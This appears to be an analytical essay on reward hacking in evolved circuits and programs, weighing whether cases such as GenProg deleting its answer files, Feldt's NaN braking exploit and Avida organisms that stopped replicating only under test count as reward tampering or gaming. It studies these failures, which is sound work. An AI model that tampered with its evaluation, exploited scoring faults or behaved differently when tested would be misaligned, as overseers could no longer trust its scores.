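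*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) traces reward hacking in general to an incomplete or incorrect fitness function, and notes that practitioners often solve it by revising the function and rerunning the search. This account fits the radio well. A revised function could score each circuit twice, once in the open and once in a metal box, and keep the lower score.

The radio counts as tampering under the outcome criterion because it had a high observed reward without being the oscillator Layzell wanted. It also meets the strong form of the criterion, because a board with every switch open would have scored close to zero. The size of the gap between observed and intended reward depends on the unstated requirement that the circuit generate the signal itself. If the radio had relayed a steady signal, there would be a gap only if that requirement counted as part of the task.

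Whether this case meets the external mechanism criterion depends on what the converter was supposed to measure. If it was supposed to measure the output's frequency, the radio changed nothing, because the converter reported that frequency as normal. If it was supposed to measure the circuit's own ability to oscillate, the radio changed how the reading depended on the task, because a circuit that could not oscillate produced the reading of one that could. The 60 Hz limit is some evidence for the second interpretation.

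But Layzell's method was meant to be unconstrained, leaving circuits free to exploit any physical property of the board and its surroundings, including ones the experimenter had not thought of. The ten successful oscillators almost certainly used the switches in ways nobody had planned, and nobody calls that tampering. With so wide a range of permitted physics, it is hard to say that an aerial made of circuit-board tracks was outside it. The first interpretation therefore seems better, and on that interpretation the radio does not meet the external criterion. This fits the distinction drawn by Leike and colleagues, for whom tampering "bypasses or changes the reward model". The radio did not bypass or change the converter or the formula, so it belongs with gaming.

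Dharna and colleagues instead classify the radio as a broken constraint, not a gamed reward. Their classification depends on how an exploit is fixed. They illustrate this with agents trained to fight battles in StarCraft II, which learned to leave the area where they had control so that the game's own AI would take over and fight for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so it counts as a constraint problem. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as reward hacking. This rule doesn't settle the radio case, because an engineer could either shield the board or change the score, and Bird and Layzell don't report doing either.

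### Whether the circuit or the search is the agent

Bird, Layzell and colleagues gave a second first-hand account in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), published in the art and science journal *Leonardo*. As first printed, the article said of the aerial and the high impedance that "we achieved this". The journal later corrected this to "The circuits achieved this" and apologised for an editorial change that had misrepresented the experiment. The correction is right that no person built the aerial, but the circuit didn't try to build one either. Whether the case counts as reward tampering depends on whether we apply the criteria to the circuit, the search or both.

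The finished circuit is a fixed arrangement of switches and transistors. It makes no decisions, so incentives can't influence it. It doesn't meet the internal mechanism criterion either. Its output depends on the radio waves that reach the aerial, but nothing in it responds to how the PC computes the score. If Layzell had raised the target to 40 kHz, the circuit would have kept relaying the same signal. In this respect it resembles the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss.

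The search selects which designs to copy, and it would have selected different ones if the target had been 40 kHz. But its only information about a circuit was a fitness score, which contained nothing about aerials, PCs or the converter. *Evolution in Materio*, a paper on using evolution to exploit the physics of materials, makes the same point about a different evolved oscillator: "Evolution does not know anything about the physical medium." Without the board, the search produces only strings of bits, which can't pick up radio waves. So the search alone couldn't relay a signal, and nothing in it represented the measurement.

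Considered together, the search and the circuits have both a choice and a way to carry it out. Two routes lead from the choice to the score:

switch settings → oscillation in the circuit → output → converter → fitness

switch settings → aerial and amplifier → relayed signal → output → converter → fitness

The formal definition of an incentive concerns optimal policies, so it is not enough that the second route raises fitness well above that of a silent circuit. The best circuits Layzell found were true oscillators, with a stronger and steadier output than the radios. If an optimal design was one of these, it gained nothing from the PCs' emissions, and strictly speaking the fitness function gave no incentive to relay them. The radios survived because this kind of search keeps whatever beats its rivals in the current generation. A lineage of radios can then get stuck, since a small change that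 makes a circuit a worse radio will usually not make it an oscillator.

This would be different if a PC had emitted a steady, strong signal at 25 kHz, because then a radio might have been the best available design. Even so, the incentive criterion requires influence on the reward process. The relayed signal reached the converter through the circuit's output, as a real oscillation would. As with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, the reading was accurate but incomplete. The criterion would count the radio as tampering only if the unwanted signal were treated as interference with the measurement, and that depends on what the converter was supposed to measure.

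If the search counts as part of the system, the internal mechanism criterion can't distinguish the radios from real oscillators. The combined system adapts to how it is scored in either case, as the heating controller and its training do when taken together.

A more informative experiment would be to wait until radios dominate a population, then put the board in a metal box and let the search continue. The radios would lose their scores, and the search would have to start again from noise or from any remaining oscillators. A population of true oscillators should be much less affected. This would show which lineages depended on an outside signal, but not that anything in the system had tracked the converter, because the box changes the signal's source and not how the PC measures it.

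If the search and the circuit are treated as one system, that system may also have met the requirement to generate its own signal. The PC that ran the search was connected to the board and may have been one of the laboratory PCs that produced the emissions, but Bird and Layzell don't specify which ones did. Layzell is unlikely to have accepted this as an oscillator, but no one can check the requirement without first defining what counts as part of the circuit.

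### The radio as a new sensor

*New Scientist* and Salon wrote that the circuit had cheated. Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. In their paper, Bird and Layzell present the radio as an achievement, a physical device that had constructed a new kind of sensor for itself.

Bird and Layzell compare this to the evolution of the mammalian ear. A bone that was part of the gill apparatus in fish later supported the jaw, and in mammals its descendants carry sound through the middle ear. Evolution made a sensor out of parts that had served other purposes, much as the search made an aerial out of tracks meant for connecting switches. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't practically reproduce this process, because its programmer has to specify in advance which features of the environment can affect which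 parts of the device. A simulated sensor can use only those features, whereas the evolvable motherboard could use radio waves in the room that nobody had specified.

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had constructed a sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded the responses he wanted with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained one of these devices to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and colleagues call both devices "epistemically autonomous", meaning that they determine for themselves which features of the world they respond to. A robot with fixed sensors can only learn new responses to what those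 sensors already register.

The comparison with Pask's ear has a weakness. Pask rewarded his device for distinguishing sounds, so sensing was the task. Layzell rewarded a frequency at the output, and the radio would have scored just as well if the signal it picked up had carried no information. The circuit did respond to something that none of its components was put there to detect, which is enough to meet the paper's definition of a novel sensor. It is unclear whether it would have been a useful one, because a receiver normally has to pick out a chosen transmission and nobody tested whether this circuit could.

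Admiration for the circuit doesn't change the verdict under the outcome criterion, because intended reward depends on what Layzell wanted when he wrote the fitness function, which was an oscillator. If he had been trying to evolve a device that responds to radio waves, the same circuit with the same score could have counted as a success.

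## Evolved circuits that depended on laboratory equipment

Before the radio, which took its signal from outside the circuit, Layzell evolved a logic gate on the same motherboard that depended on an outside component. The gate worked almost perfectly while he watched it on an oscilloscope, an instrument that draws a changing voltage on a screen, but it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

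### A gate that drained through the oscilloscope

The task was to build a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. Layzell gave the search two transistors and a 2.8-volt supply. To score a circuit, a PC applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order and averaged five readings of the output voltage for each. The score was the sum of these averages for the low inputs minus the sum for the high inputs, in millivolts. A perfect gate would score 140,000, and a circuit with a constant output would score about zero.

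For about 2,000 generations nothing worked reliably. Then a circuit began to score consistently just above zero, and 50 generations later the best scores were near 133,000. At that score, the output swings by an average of 2.66 of the available 2.8 volts. But Layzell traced the connections and found that the gate didn't use the board's zero-volt line.

Without that line the gate should have failed. After a transistor disconnects an output wire from the supply, the wire falls to zero volts only once its charge drains away. Here the charge drained through the oscilloscope, which draws a little current from whatever it measures. This one connected the output to zero volts through a resistance of 10 megohms (10 million ohms). At 2.8 volts, that resistance lets through about 0.28 millionths of an amp, enough to drain the charge.

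Such a high resistance also made the high output higher. If R_in is the resistance between the supply and the output, and R_out is the resistance between the output and zero volts, then the output voltage is

2.8 × R_out / (R_in + R_out).

If R_in is one closed switch (about 50 ohms) and the transistor's own resistance is ignored, the output reaches only 1.87 volts when the path to zero volts runs through two more closed switches. It reaches almost exactly 2.8 volts when the path runs through the oscilloscope. Layzell's previous gate, which evolved from a hand-made design and did use the zero-volt line, had peaked at a score of about 97,000.

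Bird and Layzell report that the circuit also worked in a simulation with a plain resistance in place of the oscilloscope. The gate therefore needed the oscilloscope's resistance and not its ability to measure anything. They describe the oscilloscope as the instrument used to measure the circuits' behaviour, but in the 1998 experiment the score came from a converter card in the PC. The oscilloscope only let Layzell see what the circuit was doing. It affected the score by changing the voltage that the converter read:

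oscilloscope's resistance → output voltage → converter → score

### Working on the bench or working anywhere

While the oscilloscope was attached, the gate worked as a NOT gate, and its score was accurate. If it only had to work during the test, the observed and intended rewards were equal, so this was not reward tampering under the outcome criterion. If it had to work anywhere, the intended reward was close to zero, and almost all of the score was undeserved.

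Layzell's design suggests that he wanted gates that didn't depend on the test equipment, and that he hadn't thought of the oscilloscope. He put a large resistor in the input line, partly to stop circuits from powering themselves from the test signal, which he considered undesirable in a digital device. Like the 60 Hz limit in the later oscillator experiment, the resistor blocked one way for circuits to use their surroundings.

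But no circuit works everywhere. Every gate needs a power supply, and nobody counts that as a flaw. This gate also worked almost equally well when Layzell swapped in other boards of transistors, and anyone who wanted to use it elsewhere could have soldered a 10 megohm resistor between its output and zero volts. Under the outcome criterion, a gate that lacks only one cheap part can therefore have a gap of nearly 133,000 points.

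With only two transistors, draining through the oscilloscope was probably a means to more reward, since the best gate Layzell reports without it scored much lower. (A later gate on the full board, with ten transistors, performed about as well without the oscilloscope.) But using the oscilloscope this way isn't tampering under the incentive criterion, because the oscilloscope was not part of the reward process, and the converter and the formula worked as usual. The gate improved its score by producing better output voltages, which is what the score was meant to reward.

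As with the radio, whether the gate counts as tampering under the external mechanism criterion depends on what the reading was meant to show. The oscilloscope made the reading misleading only if the reading was meant to show that the gate could work by itself, and not just what the output voltage was. Even then, it is hard to attribute the misleading reading to the circuit, since Layzell had attached the oscilloscope himself. The internal version doesn't count the gate as tampering, because nothing in the gate tracked how the PC scored it, and the gate failed without the oscilloscope.

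### The soldering iron

Some of the oscillators from Layzell's later experiment stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains.

Bird and Layzell's further tests showed that the oscillators did not need the iron in the way that the gate needed the oscilloscope. When the PC set up the circuit again, the circuit oscillated whether the iron was on or off. Disconnecting the iron had apparently stopped the oscillation by sending a tiny disturbance through the power supply.

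The circuit depended on the order in which the laboratory PC set the motherboard's switches, and it failed to oscillate if that order differed from the original. Bird and Layzell suggest that it needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. If the PC used the same order in every test, the condition was always present, so the tests could not show that the circuit needed it.

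These oscillators help test the verdict about the gate. The soldering iron was not used to measure anything, and a PC that scored the circuit after it had stopped would have correctly found no oscillation. If the gate counts as tampering because it failed when something in the laboratory changed, then the oscillators do too, though most people would just call them fragile.

### A circuit that told two tones apart

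The most famous evolved circuit also relied on physical effects that nobody had planned. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search used 100 cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable logic cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. An engineer would normally bridge that difference with a clock or timing circuit, but Thompson allowed neither.

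Each test consisted of ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the circuit's output voltage over each burst, and the score increased with the difference between the totals for the two tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit output a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

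Only 32 of the cells contributed to the circuit's behaviour. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell write that the timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

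The circuit still did the task, and the integrator measured it correctly. The finished circuit meets none of the criteria for tampering, so relying on unplanned physics is not enough to make a case tampering.

An earlier version of Thompson's score had a fault that circuits could exploit. A plain wire from input to output should have scored zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the integrator's totals for the two tones differed slightly, by about 0.7 per cent judging from the correction Thompson applied. Without the correction, wires received a small positive score, and the search could not get past them. Unlike the finished circuit, such a wire would have gained reward from a measurement fault. But it didn't cause the fault, so it would have been gaming the score rather than tampering with it.

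### Testing with other instruments

A circuit depends on test conditions if it behaves differently when those conditions change. It influences the measurement if it changes how the reading relates to its behaviour. For example, a circuit could send out a pulse that jams the converter at its highest reading. The gate depended on test conditions, but nothing Layzell reports suggests that it influenced the measurement.

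A second instrument that draws almost no current could distinguish these cases. With Layzell's gate, both instruments should show the gate working while the oscilloscope is attached, and the second should show it failing once the oscilloscope is unplugged. The two instruments would disagree if the converter were jammed.

Many hand-held voltmeters also have a resistance of 10 megohms, so someone who checked the gate with one of these instead of the oscilloscope would have restored the missing path and seen a working gate. A unity-gain buffer, an amplifier that copies a voltage while drawing almost no current, avoids this problem. Bird and colleagues include one in their diagram of the later oscillator experiment.

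Layzell could see the gate fail because its charge drained through an instrument that the scoring didn't need. If the charge had drained through the converter instead, the gate would have passed every test the PC ran, and the fault would have appeared only when someone tried to use the gate elsewhere.

If two instruments gave a circuit different scores, that would not prove the circuit had influenced either of them. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved circuits on a modern chip to produce large voltage swings. The score was the average difference between one voltage sample and the next, so it was highest for a signal that swung in step with the sampling. An instrument that sampled at another rate could give the same signal a much lower score.

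Another useful test would be to evolve Layzell's gate again without the oscilloscope. He restarted the search several times from the population at generation 2,040, and each time it reached near-perfect scores after about 50 generations. He doesn't report whether the new gates also drained through the oscilloscope. If the search did as well without it, the oscilloscope was only one way to get a high score. If the search stalled near the earlier gate's score of 97,000, the oscilloscope was probably necessary for a good gate with only two transistors.

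### Testing with other chips

Moving a finished circuit to other hardware tests a different kind of dependence, and the results vary widely:

| Circuit | New hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layzell's NOT gate | Other boards of transistors | Almost identical scores |
| Thompson's tone discriminator | Another region of the same chip | Score about 7% lower |
| Whitley and colleagues' hand-designed oscillator | Four chips of the same model | Frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz |
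| Whitley and colleagues' evolved oscillator | Three other chips of the same model | No output on two, a very different frequency on the third |

The hand-designed oscillator ran up to 6 per cent faster on one chip than on another, so an evolved circuit that relies on exact delays may well fail when moved to another chip. Temperature matters for the same reason. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it evolved, but made brief errors when he used a light bulb to warm the chip beyond that range.

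Layzell reported in 1998 that Thompson's circuit failed to work on another chip or another area of the same chip. Thompson himself reported a milder effect in another area, where the best circuit's performance fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the same population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports replicating Thompson's experiment by evolving a tone discriminator on a modern chip. Because the replication repeated the whole search on new hardware, it shows that his result did not require one particular model of chip, but not that his finished circuit would work on any other.

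Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and requiring it to do well on all of them. If a circuit is meant to work anywhere, defining the task this way in advance would leave less room to argue afterwards about how to judge the result.

Bird and colleagues point out that constraining evolution can make circuits more robust but gives up possible advantages of unconventional designs. Human engineers make a similar trade-off. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose gain, or amplifying power, varies from 200 to 800 between nominally identical parts. An amplifier built for one known gain needs only two external resistors, while a practical amplifier that tolerates the variation needs about four times as many external components.

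Testing Layzell's gate on Thompson's ten chips would probably not have exposed its fault. The gate worked with whatever transistors Layzell plugged in, and it would have passed on all ten chips if each had its own oscilloscope attached.

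## Evolved programs that deleted the answers or found existing faults

Layzell's circuits could affect their scores only through an output voltage, because the scoring formula ran on a separate PC. Evolved computer programs can affect more than their output, because a computer has to run them to test them. In one experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and to others that had deleted nothing.

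The program came from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe it as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. A user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests. GenProg makes variants of the program, runs each one against the tests and copies the variants that pass the most, so the tests serve as its fitness function.

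People usually write such tests to check the work of other people, and a variant can pass them in ways no human programmer would try. GenProg co-creator Westley Weimer gave several examples in his keynote talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). In one, a small web server had a security hole in the code that handles data sent by users. Five tests requested ordinary pages and one checked for the hole. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle that data, which closed the hole and left the ordinary pages working. After the researchers added another test, GenProg produced a good repair.

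### The missing target files

In the deletion experiment, the test compared each variant's output with the correct output stored in a text file and gave higher scores for smaller differences. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. Lehman and colleagues report that one variant had deleted all the target files when it ran. Because of the way the test function was written, it then gave that variant and all its peers perfect scores.

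The paper they cite for this, *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), doesn't mention the deletion, but it describes a set-up in which one could happen. The researchers evolved assembly code, the basic instructions a processor carries out, in populations of 40 variants. Mutation copied, removed or swapped whole instructions, with no check on whether the result was safe to run. Mutation could not create new instructions, so the original program probably already contained one that could delete a file, though a corrupted program can also jump to code elsewhere in memory. Nobody reports which program the original was.

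Schulte and colleagues ran the variants in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, so that the variants could not damage the real one. If the deletion happened in this set-up, the variants must have had access to the target files. That would not be unusual. In a GenProg exercise from UMass, the expected outputs are plain files in the same folder as the faulty program. Krakovna and colleagues write that designers commonly assume an agent can't affect the specification of its own task, and that this is true in a sandboxed simulator. The assumption was false here because part of the specification was also in the sandbox.

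Weimer's slides give a slightly different version, in which the variant deleted the trusted output and then printed nothing. If the test treated a missing file as empty, that variant would pass, but a peer that still printed something would fail. For every peer to get a perfect score, the test must have passed any output once the files were gone, perhaps because it counted the differences listed by a comparison program and found none when the comparison didn't run. Weimer also co-wrote the paper by Lehman and colleagues, and a slide has room for only a few words, so the paper's longer account is probably right about the peers. Anyone who still has the test script could check by deleting the target files and scoring a program that prints nonsense.

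### Ten variants and one deletion

How much the deleter gained depends on when the others took the test. The following numbers are invented. Ten variants take the test one after another, and each would score 60 out of 100 with the target files in place. One of them deletes the files when it runs, and from then on every score is 100. To choose a parent for the next generation, the search draws three different variants at random and copies the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. (Schulte and colleagues also chose parents from groups of three.)

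If the deleter goes sixth, it and the four variants after it score 100. Only ten of the 120 possible groups of three are drawn entirely from the five earlier variants, so a perfect scorer wins in the other 110, or 92 per cent of the time. The five perfect scorers share those wins equally, so each wins 18 per cent of the time.

| When the deleter takes the test | Perfect scores | Deleter's chance of being the parent | Chance for each earlier variant | Chance for each later variant |
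|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10% | – | 10% |
| Sixth | 5 | 18% | 2% | 18% |
| Tenth | 1 | 30% | 8% | – |

The variant that deletes the answer files never scores higher than the variants tested after it. It outscores only those tested while the files still existed, so it has no advantage if it is tested first. Unless someone restores the files, it also has no advantage in the next generation, because every variant scores 100 and the search picks which ones to copy at random.

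Giving every variant the same deserved score hides one remaining benefit of the deletion. Suppose the deleter prints nothing and deserves a zero, while the others deserve 60. Without the deletion, it would lose in every group of three. If it goes first and deletes the files, its chance of becoming the parent rises from zero to 10 per cent, the same as every other variant's.

If the test treated a missing file as an empty one, the silent deleter would score 100, variants tested earlier would keep their 60, and later ones that printed anything would get a low score. The deleter would then have the only perfect score and a 30 per cent chance, regardless of when it took the test.

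Selection also might not have acted at all. Schulte and colleagues ended a run once a variant passed every test, so GenProg could have returned the variant that deleted the answers as the finished repair without breeding from it. Lehman and colleagues report many perfect scores, which suggests that the run they describe at least went on to score other variants.

### The deleter and its peers

The deleter tampered under the outcome criterion, since a broken program got a perfect score by its own action. It also meets the external mechanism criterion. With the files in place, better output earned a better score, and without them, any output earned the same one. The deletion affected the score by a route that bypassed the output:

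variant's code → target files → comparison → score

That makes the deletion a means to more reward, so it also meets the incentive criterion, at least if "reward" means the variant's own score. If "reward" means being copied, the deletion helps only when some rival took the test earlier or when the deleter would otherwise have lost. An analyst who looked only at reproduction could therefore find an incentive in one run but not in the next, although the program did the same thing in both.

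The peers' scores were just as false, and the weak form of the outcome criterion counts them all. The strong form doesn't, because the files would have been missing whatever the peers did. The peers had no influence on the reward process, so they don't meet the incentive or external mechanism criteria either. They are like the idle heating controller whose sensor drifted, except that another candidate caused the fault.

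We can also treat the search and its whole population as one system, as we could with the radio. On that view the system tampered, because one part of it changed the scoring for all the others. This view suits someone deciding whether to trust the run. Someone deciding which variants to throw away needs a separate verdict on each, and can get it by restoring the files before each test. The other variants then return to the scores they deserve, while the variant that deleted the files deletes them again.

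Schulte and colleagues treated the evaluation of each variant as independent of the rest, which is true only if no variant can change what the next one is tested against. Restoring the files before each evaluation makes the evaluations independent again, but it doesn't correct the score of a variant that deletes the files, because the deletion happens before the comparison. Putting the files where no variant can write to them solves both problems.

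Nothing in either account suggests that the program that deleted the answers tracked how its score was computed. A random rearrangement of instructions is enough to explain the deletion. Renaming the target files would be a simple test of this, because a variant that had only acquired a command to delete a particular file would fail to find that file and lose its perfect score.

### An empty list and a somersault

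In other cases the evolved program or creature did not change the scoring but benefited from an existing fault. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

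A list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is in order if

xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

An empty list passes because it has no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order. A program that always printed 1, 2, 3 would pass too. The test didn't check that the output contained the same items as the input, which sorting also requires. The test itself was inadequate, since it ran as written and read the output correctly. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair, and recommends checking in advance whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test.

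The verdict under the strong outcome criterion again depends on the baseline. A sorting program that does nothing returns nothing, and so gets a perfect score. The repaired program therefore opened no gap compared with doing nothing, but it opened a large one compared with the faulty original, which sorted some lists and failed the test on others. The original seems the more sensible baseline for a repair.

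With Peter Krcah's jumping creatures, the choice of measure was at fault. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, and at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to

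the greatest height reached by block b during the test,

where b is the block that was closest to the ground at the start. A tower that stands still earns almost nothing under this rule. But Lehman and colleagues report that some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, and the somersault carried the foot high into the air. If the improvement was relative to the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, the foot rose almost 70 centimetres, which a pole of about that length can manage by turning upside down.

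The account gives no sign of a fault in the simulated physics, and the foot really was that high. The measurement was accurate but was of the wrong thing, as with the Lego block that a robot arm flipped over. A better measure would track the height of the body's lowest point at each moment and take the maximum. A somersaulting pole would then get no credit until every part of it had left the ground.

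The creature's influence on the measurement doesn't count as tampering under the external mechanism criterion. The shape of its body determined which block Krcah's program would follow, but Krcah's rule was supposed to pick a different block for each body, so this influence was within the range the designer had allowed for.

### Landing an aircraft with an impossible number

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve programs to control the brakes for landing aircraft, a task described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998). An aircraft weighing between 4 and 25 tonnes catches a cable on the runway, and the program adjusts the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. The aircraft must stop within 335 metres, while the force on the cable stays below 360 kilonewtons and the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g. The force at the aircraft's hook also has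 a limit. A simulator models the landing, and the scoring program adds a penalty for every limit the landing breaks, so a perfect score is zero.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once. These programs seemed able to stop even heavy bombers smoothly. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to overflow, in which a number too large for the computer to store can roll over to zero, like the mileage counter on an old car. The programs applied a braking force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which made the landing look perfectly gentle.

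In Feldt's own earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), the programs instead returned "not-a-number" (NaN) in a specific state of the simulation. Computers use NaN for the result of a meaningless calculation, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator didn't handle it correctly and recorded success even though no energy had gone into braking.

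The NaN account fits the scoring better. With zero braking force, the aircraft should have run past the 335-metre limit and received a heavy penalty. But the 1998 simulator was written in Java, which follows the standard arithmetic for decimal numbers, and in that arithmetic any check of whether NaN is greater than a limit is false. If the force, the stopping distance and the deceleration all became NaN, none would have exceeded its limit and the program would have received no penalty. A huge force may have been the first step, because a number that is too large becomes infinity instead of rolling over to zero, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. The two accounts may therefore describe the same fault. This is a reconstruction, since neither account includes the simulator's code.

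According to Feldt's 2002 report, every program in the population soon used the exploit. As in the case of the deleted files, all the programs had perfect scores, but here each one had inherited the exploit and used it itself. Each would therefore have kept its false score if tested alone in a fresh copy of the simulator.

Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing step by step, then repaired the simulator and restarted the experiment. In the results published in 1998, which presumably come after the repair, the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings. In a follow-up, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), none of the 400 programs exceeded the limit on the cable force. The 1998 paper doesn't mention the exploit, but it warns that the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure" because it evaluates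 every program.

### Whether only the deletion is tampering

The deletion seems different in kind from the other cases, because it is the only one in which a program changed something that the scoring relied on for everyone. The criteria support that impression only in part:

| Case | What failed | Outcome, weak | Outcome, strong | Incentive | Mechanism, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that deleted the files | Target files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
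| Its later peers | Target files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Empty list | Test | Yes | Yes, compared with the original program | No | No |
| Somersault | Choice of measure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aircraft braking | Simulated physics | Yes | Yes | Only if the simulator is part of the reward process | Only if the simulator is part of the reward process |

All five cases belong in one group under the weak outcome criterion, while the external mechanism criterion separates the deletion from the empty list and the somersault. Whether any other case belongs with the deletion under that second criterion depends on how the aircraft case is classified.

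Weimer's list of GenProg's mishaps also includes programs that killed the parent shell, the process that had started them. Others used up so much memory that the operating system shut down processes to recover it, sometimes including GenProg. These programs broke the reward process without any obvious gain, like the heating controller that knocked its own sensor, so they count as reward tampering under the external mechanism criterion but not under the incentive criterion. Programs that slept forever are a milder case. The researchers had limited each program's processor time to catch endless loops, but a sleeping program uses none. The limit worked as designed, and the reading of processor time was correct.

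GenProg also produced an exploit similar to the aircraft one. While repairing PHP, a programming language, it made the program crash on every test, and the crashes counted as passes. Unix reports how a program ended in a single number that combines the program's exit code with the signal that killed it, if there was one. PHP's test software and GenProg's interpreted this number differently. A likely explanation is that one of them read only the exit code, which is zero after a crash, the same value that normally means success. The crash exploited this existing mismatch without altering either piece of software.

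The same defence can be made for the overflow. The force calculation followed the same rule before and after the program ran, and it was already wrong about enormous forces before any program had produced one. The "intended range" in Everitt and colleagues' definition applies to the relationship between the world and the reading, not to the size of the inputs. On this view, the overflow counts as gaming because the program produced a force for which a fixed rule gives the wrong answer, much as some robots learned to produce images that a visual detector misreads.

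The defence is weaker if the value was NaN, because any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. Once a program had returned it, the simulated speed and position could have become NaN for the rest of the landing, and nothing the program did afterwards would have changed its score. Taping a picture over a camera lens similarly keeps the reading the same whatever happens.

Whether this counts as tampering depends on the simulator's role. If the simulator is the world in which the task takes place, the simulated aircraft was the only aircraft, and it had no other, true speed that went unrecorded. The physics broke down, and the scoring program accurately reported the result. But if the simulator is an instrument for finding out how a controller would perform on a real runway, the controller disabled that instrument for the length of one landing, which is tampering. Feldt wanted controllers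 that could stop aircraft, which favours the second view, but the same reasoning would make most simulator exploits tampering. In an experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues also recount, simulated soft robots shrank to a few cells because the simulator used longer time steps for small bodies. The robots sank slightly into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the force that pushed them back out let them vibrate across the floor. Their bodies changed a setting of the simulator, but through a rule its programmers had written for that purpose.

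The first view seems better for simulated tasks in general, because it distinguishes a badly built world from a damaged measurement. Under this view, the deletion is the only tampering among the four experiments, but the aircraft case comes close, and an experiment could show how close. Feldt's programs set a new brake pressure for every ten metres of cable. An experimenter could run one of them until it returned its first impossible value, then finish the landing once with a good controller and once with a controller that never brakes. If both landings got the same perfect score, the exploit had made the score stop depending on the landing at all. If the scores differed, the exploit had only made the simulator miscalculate one moment of the landing.

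## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran an experiment in which the test measured every organism's behaviour correctly, but the organisms behaved differently outside the test. In the deletion and aircraft cases, by contrast, the test or the simulator failed.

The organisms were short computer programs that copy themselves. They ran in Avida, a platform for experiments with evolving programs of this kind (Ofria and Wilke, *Avida*, 2004). Avida has no fitness function, so the programs that copy themselves fastest spread. It also gives each organism numbers and runs its code faster if it does certain calculations with them, such as addition, so the organism can replicate faster.

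Ofria was studying what happens when mutations are very common. In a book chapter on the system, Ofria and Wilke explain that a slower organism can then outcompete a faster one. Suppose one organism makes ten copies a day but mutations ruin eight, while another makes six and mutations ruin one. The slower organism leaves five working offspring and the faster one only two. To study this robustness to mutations by itself, Ofria wanted to stop organisms from gaining speed by doing calculations.

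He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a test environment. Avida removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population.

### The same numbers in every test

Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually traced the rise to the test environment, which gave the organisms the same numbers every time, according to a paper he wrote with Lehman and colleagues. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test with a replication rate of zero, then replicated faster than their parents in the main population, where the numbers varied.

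A rate of zero would not have looked odd, because some mutations are lethal and Ofria's rule removed only mutants that were too fast.

Ofria had told the story slightly differently in Carl Zimmer's 2005 article for Discover. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. They would then have lost their extra speed but could have kept copying themselves at the basic rate. Either behaviour passes the test. The measured rates would show which one occurred, but neither account includes them or the code of any organism that did this.

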